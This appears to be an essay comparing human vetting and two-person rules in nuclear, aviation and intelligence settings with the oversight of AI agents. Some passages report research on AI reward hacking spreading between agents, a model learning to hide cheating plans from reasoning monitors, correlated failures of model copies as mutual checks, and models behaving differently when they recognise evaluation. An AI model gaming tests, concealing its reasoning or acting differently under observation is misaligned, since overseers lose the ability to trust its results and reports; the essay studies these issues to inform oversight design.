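Now suppose that a tenth of each officer's failures have a cause that also makes the other fail. For instance, both might believe the same forged message or give in to the same threat. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that both fail for unrelated reasons is still less than 1 in a million and barely changes the total. The second officer now makes the crew only about ten times safer.

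If each person fails with probability *p* and a share *s* of those failures is common to both, the chance that both fail is approximately *sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)². The table applies this formula to an individual failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both fail | Improvement over one person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
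| 10 per cent | 1 in 9,900 | 10 times |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 2,000 | 2 times |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | None |

Even a 1 per cent share of common causes removes most of the benefit. A third officer would not restore it if the same causes affected all three. Better vetting still helps, because it lowers *p*, but the crew also needs officers who are unlikely to fail for the same reasons. The ban on pairing two people with interim certification follows this logic, since neither person's investigation is complete.

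### Conspiracy and coercion

The assumption of one shared failure in ten is only an illustration, and evidence about real crews is scarce. The closest figure in Bunn and Sagan is from a database of insider crimes, where conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of cases. They also report that insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities conspired in 1998 to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Experts still tend to discount the danger. In a survey of nuclear security specialists from most of the countries that hold such material, most rated a lone insider as a highly credible threat, but none rated a group of insiders that highly.

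The two 10 per cent figures match by coincidence. The database figure is the share of crimes that involved several insiders, while the calculation uses the chance that a second person fails when the first one does. A list of crimes is not enough to estimate that chance because it omits the colleagues who refused to join in. The database could also make conspiracy look rarer than it would be under a two-person rule, since a thief who can act alone has little reason to involve anyone else, but one who needs a second key must recruit or coerce someone. A fixed share of common causes may be a reasonable model for accidents and sudden illness, but it is a poor one for people who study the safeguards and adapt, as the FBI spy Robert Hanssen did.

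The vault at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004, thieves dressed as policemen came to the managers' homes, took both families hostage, and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but the court acquitted him. If both managers were honest, vetting could not have prevented the robbery, because the threat to their families still gave them a reason to comply. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of major crimes that found that such coercion often succeeded.

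A missile crew is harder to coerce in this way because it works underground behind a blast door, and normally a second crew somewhere else must also act. Distance does not protect against every common cause of failure, though, because all the crews receive the same order and check it against the same codes. If a mistaken order carried valid codes, every crew would probably treat it as genuine, and adding crews would not help.

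### Two copies of one model

An organisation might try to apply the two-person rule to AI by requiring two agents to approve a dangerous action. If both agents are copies of one model, their instructions may differ and their answers may vary randomly, but their training is the same. The second copy can catch a random error, but it is much less likely to catch one that comes from training.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often copies of a model fail together. The researchers ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored the results with fixed rules instead of an AI judge. When both agents were copies of the same small model, both failed on 90 per cent of the missions on which either failed. If the two fail equally often, then when one fails, the other also fails about 95 per cent of the time. With that overlap,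 if each copy failed once in 1,000 missions, both would fail together about once in 1,060, so the second copy would add almost no protection.

That calculation applies the 90 per cent figure to a much rarer kind of failure, which may behave differently. Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn that such overlap measures depend on how often each agent fails. They found that replacing one copy with a different model weakened the link between failures, but choosing a model from a different company brought no further significant improvement.

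Adding more copies does not solve the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. If the errors of *N* estimates have an average correlation *r*, the estimates are worth *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Thirty answers from a typical model were worth about 1.08 independent answers. Thirty answers from different models had a lower correlation, 0.59, but were still worth only 1.65.

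Larger comparisons also find that different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

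Shared wrong answers are a particular problem for a two-agent rule because agreement looks like confirmation. If the agents made different mistakes, their disagreement would at least prompt someone to check. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they had different developers and designs. An organisation that picks the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects.

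The correlation between two models' errors may also depend on the task. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from separate research and a surprising event makes almost any sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. For Claude and Gemini alone, Spiro found a correlation of 0.74, but *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports only 0.12 across 62 tasks. The same paper reports an average correlation of 0.90 between errors in a group of other models.

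Testing two models separately cannot establish how often they would fail together. If each fails once in 1,000 trials, they could fail together as often as once in 1,000 trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that joint failures are rarer than 1 in a million, a tester would need about three million joint trials without a joint failure. No military could run that experiment on launch officers. It may be possible with AI agents, but the result would hold only for situations like those in the trials. The studies above also measured mistakes, so they do not show how often two models would share a harmful propensity.

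### Cheating that spreads

Two agents with different flaws can still fail together if one influences the other. Agents did act together in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied such influence between agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

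About 80 per cent of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, they cheated 7 per cent of the time. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Under a two-agent rule, two independent agents that each cheat 7 per cent of the time would both cheat roughly once in 200 cases. If the second agent first sees the other's cheat marked as accepted, and then cheats 94 per cent of the time, both would cheat about once in 15 cases.

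The label seems to have acted partly as permission. When Vaid added a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Most agents still copied the cheat, which suggests they also learned a method from it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat also cheated. So a cheat can set a bad example for the next agent even when a reviewer rightly rejects it.

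Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, in which agents saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, however, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

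Copying varied widely between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted, so the results do not show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use.

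People copy each other too, as the Malmstrom officers did. The launch procedure limits this by having each officer decode the order separately before they compare results, whereas Vaid's agents could read their teammates' work before submitting their own. Timing also mattered when an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, and 82 per cent cheated if the record had already marked it as accepted.

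## Reactor operators and psychological screening

Unlike a missile crew, which trains for an order that may never come, a reactor operator controls a working reactor on every shift. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires operators to prove their skill on a simulator of their own plant. Separate rules require the plant's owner to check that they are trustworthy. The skill test closely resembles the job, but the owner has to infer future conduct from questionnaires, records and colleagues' reports.

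### Earning and keeping a licence

*Operators' Licenses*, Part 55 in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out the NRC's licensing rules. Applicants must complete the plant's training, pass a medical examination, and carry out at least five significant control operations that affect the chain reaction or power level, either in the plant or on a simulator. They then take a written examination and an operating test.

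The written examination draws its questions from 14 subjects, from the physics of fission to emergency procedures. Senior operators, who direct the other operators, answer questions on seven more. The operating test consists of a walk through the plant and simulator exercises. Applicants must respond to alarms, keep the reactor cool and work with the rest of the control room team while following the plant's procedures.

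A plant may write these tests itself if the NRC approves them. But when the NRC (1998) adopted this arrangement, it continued to conduct and grade the operating test itself. AI developers usually write, run and grade their own tests.

Applicants who fail can apply again after two months. The wait rises to six months after a second failure and two years after each later one, which makes it hard to pass through persistence alone. An AI developer can adjust a model and retest it the same day, as often as it likes, so a model that eventually passes may have been fitted to the test more than to the job.

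A licence lasts six years and covers only specified controls at a specified facility. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also have a medical examination every two years, and an employer who learns that an operator has a permanent condition making them unfit must tell the NRC within 30 days.

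Reactor operators retrain continuously, in consecutive programmes of up to two years. Each programme includes a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. Operators practise some emergencies every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and must keep up with changes to the plant's design and procedures.

### Checks on trustworthiness

A second rule, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, applies to everyone who enters a plant's protected areas without an escort and to anyone who could affect safety electronically, even remotely. Like most US rules on insider risk, it would not clearly cover an AI agent with the same remote access.

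The plant's owner must verify the person's identity, question past employers, check references, and review credit and criminal records. Everyone takes a standardised psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist sets thresholds for each of its scales in advance, and anyone who scores beyond a threshold has a clinical interview. Reactor operators have the interview whatever their score. They repeat the psychological assessment every five years, and the owner rechecks their criminal and credit records every three years.

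Between these checks, the plant relies on behavioural observation. All workers learn to recognise behaviour that might threaten safety or security, pass an exam on this, and take refresher training about once a year. They must report concerns about colleagues, and supervisors review each worker every year. If a report gives the responsible official reason to doubt someone, the official must suspend or end that person's access during the investigation.

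### Random drug tests

Part 26 of the NRC's regulations also requires drug and alcohol testing, before workers gain access and at random afterwards. Random tests find few violations, according to the NRC's *Operating Experience and Status of Regulatory Issues* (2021).

| Share of random tests that were positive | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant employees | 0.17% | 0.19% | 0.23% |
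| Contractors | 0.68% | 0.86% | 0.92% |
| All workers | 0.37% | 0.45% | 0.49% |

These figures count refusals and tampered samples as positives. The overall rate is close to the 0.39 per cent in the NRC's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 2000*. Random testing may deter drug use as well as detect it, so a low rate could mean that the programme works, that few workers would have used drugs anyway, or that some users escape detection.

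The NRC's *Program Updates* (2023) reports 264 attempts to cheat on drug tests in 2022, about 30 per cent of all drug-testing violations. The count omits anyone who cheated successfully. Contractors made 94 per cent of the recorded attempts, and most attempts occurred during the screening before access. A common method is to submit synthetic urine. Workers who are caught are permanently banned from unescorted access.

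Plants also test the laboratories by sending them samples of known content disguised as workers' samples. In 2022 one laboratory missed a disguised positive because a staff member had entered the wrong testing code. A regulator could check AI evaluators in a similar way by giving them a model it knows is flawed.

### The 2026 proposal

In June 2026 the NRC proposed relaxing many of these checks in response to a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would halve the annual random testing rate for most plant employees, from 50 to 25 per cent, but keep it at 50 per cent for licensed operators and security staff. If each selection is independent, a worker has about a 22 per cent chance of going three years without a test at the 50 per cent rate, and about a 47 per cent chance at the 25 per cent rate.

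The proposal would also end repeat credit checks, which the NRC says add little to criminal record updates and behavioural observation. Supervisors would no longer have to write an annual review of workers they see often enough to judge. Plants could use saliva samples for all drug tests, which would make cheating harder because staff directly observe the collection.

Plants must now provide "high assurance" that their workers are trustworthy, and the new text would require "reasonable assurance" instead. This change is smaller than it looks, because the NRC decided in 2016 that the two phrases meant the same thing in practice. It also decided that security rules should not aim for zero risk.

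A more substantial change would exempt some plants from psychological assessments. To qualify, an owner would have to show that no attacker the NRC assumes a plant could face would be able to cause a radiation release above set limits, even if no guard or operator intervened. The reasoning is that a plant's design can make vetting less important. The same reasoning would support lighter alignment checks for an AI agent whose permissions rule out serious damage, provided that those restrictions hold even when the agent tries to get around them.

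The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers guards, barriers and cybersecurity, would save about $45 million to $52 million a year. The package does not change the operator licensing rules in Part 55. The security changes still appeared to be pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major reactor rule completed under the order.

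### What psychological tests predict

The access rule does not specify a test, but the nuclear industry has usually used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which psychologists developed to help diagnose mental disorders. The MMPI-2, a widely used version, has 567 statements that the person marks true or false.

Several of the test's scales are designed to detect unreliable answers. One counts claims to be free of small faults that nearly everyone has, and another detects subtler defensiveness. A third counts symptoms that very few people report, which can reveal exaggeration or careless answering. Others compare answers to paired statements to check for consistency. These scales can show that someone is presenting an unrealistically good picture of themselves, but not what they are hiding. Many honest applicants also try to look good when a job is at stake.

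Employers have more evidence about integrity tests, which ask about honesty, rule-breaking and related attitudes. Researchers usually express a test's validity as a correlation with later performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In 1993 Deniz Ones and colleagues combined hundreds of results and estimated a correlation of 0.41 between integrity test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance.

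Later estimates are lower. In 2012 Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues applied stricter criteria for including studies and found a correlation of 0.15. The figure was 0.27 in studies by the tests' publishers and 0.12 in other studies. For harmful conduct at work, the correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct but only 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. The higher figure may be partly because people who admit to bad attitudes on a test are also readier to admit to bad behaviour.

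Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier researchers had often overcorrected for the fact that employers can observe only the applicants they hire. Their revised figures were 0.31 for integrity tests, 0.19 for conscientiousness and 0.09 for emotional stability, the trait closest to what the nuclear screening looks for. The figure for work samples, the category most like a simulator exercise, fell from 0.54 to 0.33, barely above the figure for integrity tests. This comparison is a little unfair to the operating test, which has to exclude people who cannot run the plant safely but does not need to rank those who can.

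A correlation of 0.31 is useful to an employer who hires many people. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 60 per cent of applicants in the top half of the test will perform above average, compared with 40 per cent of those in the bottom half.

Sabotage is much harder to predict because it is so rare. Suppose that 1 applicant in 100,000 would commit it, and a test tracked this tendency as well as integrity tests track job performance. A plant that rejected the worst-scoring tenth of applicants would turn away 10,000 of every 100,000 and still have only about a 54 per cent chance of catching the saboteur.

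Researchers can test whether psychological screening predicts job performance by comparing scores with the performance of thousands of employees, but there are too few saboteurs to test whether it predicts sabotage. A saboteur also has a stronger reason than most applicants to fake the answers, and may decide to commit sabotage years after taking the test. Screening is easier to defend as a way to find serious disorders that could impair an operator's work, because such disorders are far more common than plans for sabotage.

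### Sharif Mobley

Sharif Mobley passed background checks and worked as a labourer for contractors at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. Yemen detained him in 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda and accused him of killing a guard while trying to escape. Former colleagues then recalled militant remarks that they had not reported at the time, including one about a possible holy war.

There is no known evidence that Mobley damaged a plant, and the remarks may have seemed less alarming before the arrest. Still, behavioural observation is meant to pick up remarks like these. A records check could not have found them, and psychological tests are designed to detect disorders, which a person with extreme political views may not have.

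Better reporting would have drawbacks too. Workers may hesitate to report a colleague for talking about religion, sometimes for good reason, and a plant that encouraged such reports would receive many about harmless people. Contractors also move between sites, so no one group of colleagues may know them for long.

### The Germanwings co-pilot

The co-pilot who crashed a Germanwings airliner in March 2015, killing all 150 people on board, had suffered a serious depressive episode during training. The German authorities later issued a medical certificate that would lapse if the depression returned. Symptoms reappeared in late 2014. The co-pilot saw several doctors, one of whom recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but kept flying and did not tell the airline.

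France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in 2016 that the system had relied on pilots to report their own decline between medical examinations. It said the co-pilot probably kept silent because he feared losing the right to fly and lacked insurance against the resulting loss of income. His doctors did not alert the authorities either. German rules did not make clear when a danger to the public outweighed a patient's confidentiality.

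A more thorough psychological test might not have helped, since the co-pilot already knew about the illness and had strong reasons to hide it. The BEA therefore recommended clearer rules for doctors, support from fellow pilots, and measures to reduce the financial cost of reporting an illness. A reactor operator who reports depression may face a similar risk to their career.

Something similar can happen when developers train AI. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for revealing plans to cheat in its written reasoning, it learned to cheat without revealing the plans. The model could have learned this without fearing anything, because the training penalised disclosure more reliably than it penalised cheating.

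Within days of the crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. If one pilot left, a flight attendant would usually come in. The agency relaxed the advice in 2016 and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks. Lufthansa and its subsidiaries, including Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017, arguing that it did not make flights safer and that the extra movement kept the secure door open for longer.

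The cockpit rule was weaker than the two-person rule for nuclear weapons because a flight attendant could let a locked-out captain back in or raise the alarm, but might not recognise a dangerous change to the controls in time.

### Personality tests for language models

Several research groups have studied whether language models' answers to personality questionnaires are meaningful. Greg Serapio-García and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger models trained to follow instructions gave consistent answers. Their scores also matched the traits that software detected in social media posts the models wrote, which is evidence that a questionnaire can predict a model's writing style.

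Predicting a model's actions is harder. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), by Pengrui Han and colleagues, compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour in tasks that measured traits such as risk-taking and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The self-descriptions did not reliably predict the behaviour. Instructing a model to adopt a particular personality changed its questionnaire answers as intended, but changed its behaviour little or inconsistently. Jana Jung and colleagues found the same year that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match their conduct in realistic tasks, and sometimes pointed in the opposite direction.

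Models also present themselves favourably. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues showed in 2024 that models gave more socially desirable answers when they were given more of a questionnaire at once, which made its purpose easier to infer. The MMPI's checks for faking would be a poor remedy because they treat a denial of common faults as suspicious. Almost every human has those faults, but a model that denies ever losing its temper could be telling the truth.

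The propensity battery by Romero and colleagues may be a better starting point, because its items measure how a model handles a task rather than how it describes itself. Its developers would still need to show that scores predict behaviour in real use. Employers have collected such evidence about people for decades, and the correlations between test scores and behaviour are modest.

### Operating tests for AI

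Examiners who test operators in a simulator assume that candidates will behave the same way on shift. This is fairly safe for skill, because knowing that they are in a simulator does not enable operators to control a reactor they do not understand. It is less safe for propensity, because a careless operator can be careful during an examination. AI models that recognize when they are being evaluated may do the same, so an operating test for AI would be better evidence of what a model can do than of what it will do.

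Some of the NRC's requirements for operator examinations would still improve tests of AI agents. A plant must keep checking that its simulator responds as the real reactor would, and correct any discrepancies. For AI, this would mean testing an agent with the tools, permissions and instructions it will have in use. The NRC also considers an examination compromised if any activity affects its fairness, "regardless of intent". By that standard, a developer that accidentally included test questions in a model's training data would have to replace them.

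Requalification is harder to adapt to AI. The NRC's schedule suits human operators because their skills fade gradually and most of the changes they must learn about are changes to the plant. An AI operator can itself change suddenly, and a yearly test would be of little use if the developer replaced the model a week later. An equivalent rule would therefore approve a particular version of the model and require a new test after each update.

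Developers could reasonably object that they revise instructions and software constantly, and that a full examination each time would delay every update, including safety fixes. As a compromise, they could run a short automated test after every change and reserve the full examination for a new model, new tools or wider access. The short test would need to cover behaviour that the developer did not mean to change, since a small revision can have unexpected effects.

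## Intelligence officers, security clearances and the polygraph

A simulator test can expose an unskilled reactor operator, but a skills test won't expose a spy who does the job well. Intelligence agencies therefore search a candidate's life for reasons to doubt their loyalty or judgement, and some also use a polygraph, or lie detector. Spies are so rare that most of the people either method flags will be innocent, even if the method is accurate.

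### From questionnaire to decision

A Top Secret clearance makes someone eligible to see the most sensitive of the three levels of classified information. An agency has to sponsor the candidate, who then fills in a questionnaire called Standard Form 86. It covers every home and job of the past ten years, as well as foreign contacts, debts, arrests, drug use and some aspects of mental health. Knowingly giving a false answer is a crime.

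Investigators compare the answers with police, credit and other records. They interview the candidate, neighbours, colleagues and others who may know things the candidate left out. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95 per cent of this work for the federal government, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025).

The file then goes to an adjudicator, usually at the agency that wants to employ the person. The adjudicator applies 13 guidelines, which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that may ease it. For instance, having a brother who works for a foreign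 government raises a concern about foreign influence, but the concern is smaller if the two siblings rarely speak and the country is friendly.

The adjudicator must judge the "whole person" rather than apply a pass mark to each guideline. This means weighing how serious and recent any misconduct was, how old the person was, whether they acted freely, whether they have changed, and how likely they are to do it again. A candidate who used cocaine at 19 and admits it at 35 may well get a clearance, but hiding it would raise a new concern under the personal conduct guideline. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must resolve it in favour of national security, which means accepting that some trustworthy people will be refused.

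### Holders, delays and denials

According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), 4,243,937 people were eligible for a clearance on 1 October 2019, 1,384,060 of them at Top Secret level. About 2.9 million of those eligible had access to classified information, and the rest held jobs that might require it at short notice. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carried out 142,800 Top Secret investigations in the 2025 fiscal year, according to testimony by its acting director, Justin Overbaugh, in *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System* (2026).

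The wait for a Top Secret clearance has shortened. A speaker at a 2024 Senate Intelligence Committee hearing recalled that it took about two years on average when the backlog was at its worst. In January to March 2026, the fastest 90 per cent of cases in the category that includes Top Secret took an average of 148 days from start to finish, against a target of 75. These figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), issued by the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials in charge of reforming the system. In the following quarter, the investigation alone took 67 days for the fastest 90 per cent and 82 days for all cases.

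Older figures need more caution. GAO found that from 2020 to 2024 DCSA dropped the slowest tenth of cases separately for each phase of the process, when it should have dropped the same cases from every phase. This made every phase look faster than it was. At one agency, the first phase appeared to take 28 days but took 36.

Denial rates are harder to find. The law requires ODNI to tell Congress what percentage of the intelligence agencies' cases end in denial or revocation, but ODNI blacked out the percentages in the published version of its 2019 report, so outsiders cannot tell how selective the agencies are. Even a published rate would not show how many of the rejected candidates would have done harm.

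Many people start work before their vetting is finished. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of workers in all kinds of vetting begin on a preliminary decision, based on a form that raises no concerns, fingerprints and a few quick checks. The estimate uses data from only about half of agencies.

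### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

Investigators used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years. An officer who ran up gambling debts in the first year might attract no official attention until the fifth. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform programme that began in 2018, replaces this cycle with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records and send an alert when something new appears. Staff then decide whether to investigate. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

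By then, continuous vetting covered 78 per cent of the vetted workforce, including people in positions of public trust who handle no secrets. The Performance Accountability Council still rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor", because improvements to the checks were running late. Overbaugh told Congress that the account of progress given by DCSA's previous leaders had been "too rosy". The computer system meant to support the whole reform is now due in the 2028 fiscal year.

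Checking more often also produces more alerts. The Department of Homeland Security handled over 500,000 in one quarter and took an average of 13 days to review each one, as Jamison reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026). The department classed 92 per cent as low risk, 6 per cent as medium and 2 per cent, or about 10,000 alerts, as high. At DCSA, open investigations prompted by alerts tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council. A contractor's head of security complained in September that unresolved alerts were keeping cleared employees from moving to new posts.

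Continuous vetting shortens the time between an event and its discovery, but only for events that leave a record, such as an arrest or a bankruptcy. A change of political conviction leaves no record, and a careful spy can keep payments out of any account that the computers check.

### AI in the background check

DCSA is also trying to speed up vetting with AI. One of its officials said the aim is for AI to handle "little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a person (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The agency says AI is taking background checks from "months to hours", but published processing times do not yet show gains on that scale.

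Simpler automation is already common. By mid-2026, 39 agencies used a service called eVetting, which decides straightforward cases without a manual review. Automation should make decisions more consistent, but one bad rule or one blind spot in a model will affect every similar case.

Using AI to judge whether someone is lying is more contentious. Critics argue that AI-aided scanning of speech patterns, vocal stress or facial expressions has no scientific backing and will compound errors, as Sternstein (2026) reported in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* Their objection builds on a long dispute over the polygraph itself.

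### The polygraph's arithmetic

Most people with a Top Secret clearance never take a polygraph test, but the CIA, the National Security Agency and some other employers require one. Sensors record the person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The examiner looks for stronger reactions to relevant questions than to comparison questions. A relevant question might be whether the person has passed secrets to a foreign power. Both lying and the fear of being disbelieved can cause a stronger reaction.

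Congress and the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, wanted to know whether the polygraph was accurate enough for screening employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) addressed the question with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, who take a polygraph test more accurate than any real one is likely to be. The examiners can choose a sensitive threshold, failing people who show even fairly weak signs of deception, or a lenient one, failing only those who show strong signs.

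| Threshold and result | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Sensitive: pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Lenient: fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Lenient: pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

With the sensitive threshold, 8 of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, or 0.5 per cent. With the lenient threshold, 2 of the 41 are spies, or about 5 per cent. That group is small enough to investigate thoroughly, but 8 of the 10 spies have passed and may now attract less suspicion. The lenient test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

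The general formula, known as Bayes' theorem, needs three numbers. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of spies that the test detects, and *f* the share of loyal employees that it wrongly fails, then the share of failures who are spies is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For the sensitive threshold, *b* is 0.001, *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.16, so 0.5 per cent of those who fail are guilty. If the police gave the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, only *b* would change, rising to 0.5. The share of failures who are guilty would then be 83 per cent. A detective and a security officer could therefore hold opposite views of the polygraph and both be right about its use in their own work.

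To overcome this, better technology would have to cut the false positive rate about two-hundredfold, from 16 per cent to 0.08 per cent. Even then, a test that caught 8 of the 10 spies would wrongly fail about 8 of the 9,990 loyal employees, so only half of the people who failed would be spies.

### Why the assumed accuracy is generous

The table assumes an accuracy index of 0.90. This means that if examiners tested one liar and one truthful person, both picked at random, the liar would look more deceptive 90 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.50.

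The National Research Council found 57 studies good enough for estimating accuracy. All concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four added the kind of general questions that examiners use in screening. A volunteer who took an envelope from a desk an hour ago knows exactly what they are lying about. In screening, however, an employee asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may think of a careless remark at dinner and react strongly even when answering honestly.

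The studies probably overstate the polygraph's accuracy even when it is used to investigate specific incidents. Volunteers in a laboratory have little to lose, and conditions vary less than in real use. In field studies, the examiner often knew the other evidence in the case, and researchers seldom had independent proof of who was lying. Most of the people tested had no training in countermeasures, the physical or mental tricks for distorting the readings. A foreign intelligence service can provide such training, so the test may be least accurate on the people agencies most need to catch.

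The assumed base rate may also be too high. The National Research Council counted one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. If 1 employee in 100,000 is a spy, the sensitive threshold wrongly fails about 20,000 loyal people for each spy it catches. Many spies may never have been found, but even if there were ten times as many, there would still be about 2,000 false alarms for each one caught.

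The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, is more optimistic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the association cites 80 research projects with accuracy between 80 and 98 per cent, and argues that the body reacts the same way whether the questions concern a crime or a career. Even at the top of that range, if the test caught 98 per cent of spies and cleared 98 per cent of loyal employees, about 200 loyal people would fail alongside the 10 spies.

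### Deterrence and admissions

The better case for the polygraph is that it deters some people and leads others to confess, which it can do even if it is inaccurate. Someone who expects to face the test may decide not to apply, or never start copying documents. When an examiner says that the chart shows a reaction and asks if anything might explain it, the person may admit to a hidden foreign contact or to keeping classified papers at home. Investigators can check that kind of admission, unlike a jump in heart rate.

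The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening probably has some value as a deterrent. It also pointed out that this value depends on people believing in the test, so a spy who has read the research has less to fear. Officials who believe in the test may also relax other safeguards once an officer has passed. No one has measured how many spies the polygraph deters, and doing so would be very hard.

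In 2006, the Department of Energy stopped using polygraphs to screen employees without a specific cause, but kept them for random checks and for people whose conduct had already raised concern. The Congressional Research Service reported that the number of people subject to testing fell from an earlier estimate of more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. Testing people already under suspicion is much easier to justify statistically. If 1 in 10 of them were spies, about 36 per cent of those who failed under the sensitive threshold would be spies, instead of 0.5 per cent.

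The intelligence agencies kept their screening tests. The clearance guidelines offer some protection, since adjudicators may not take adverse action based on a polygraph reading without other significant information. William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the later studies in 2019 and concluded that the National Research Council's criticisms still held.

### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. He paid cash for a $540,000 house on a government salary and said that his wife's family had money. A colleague reported the spending in 1989, but the CIA was slow to pursue it. Investigators looking for the source of the agency's losses eventually matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, and the FBI arrested him in 1994.

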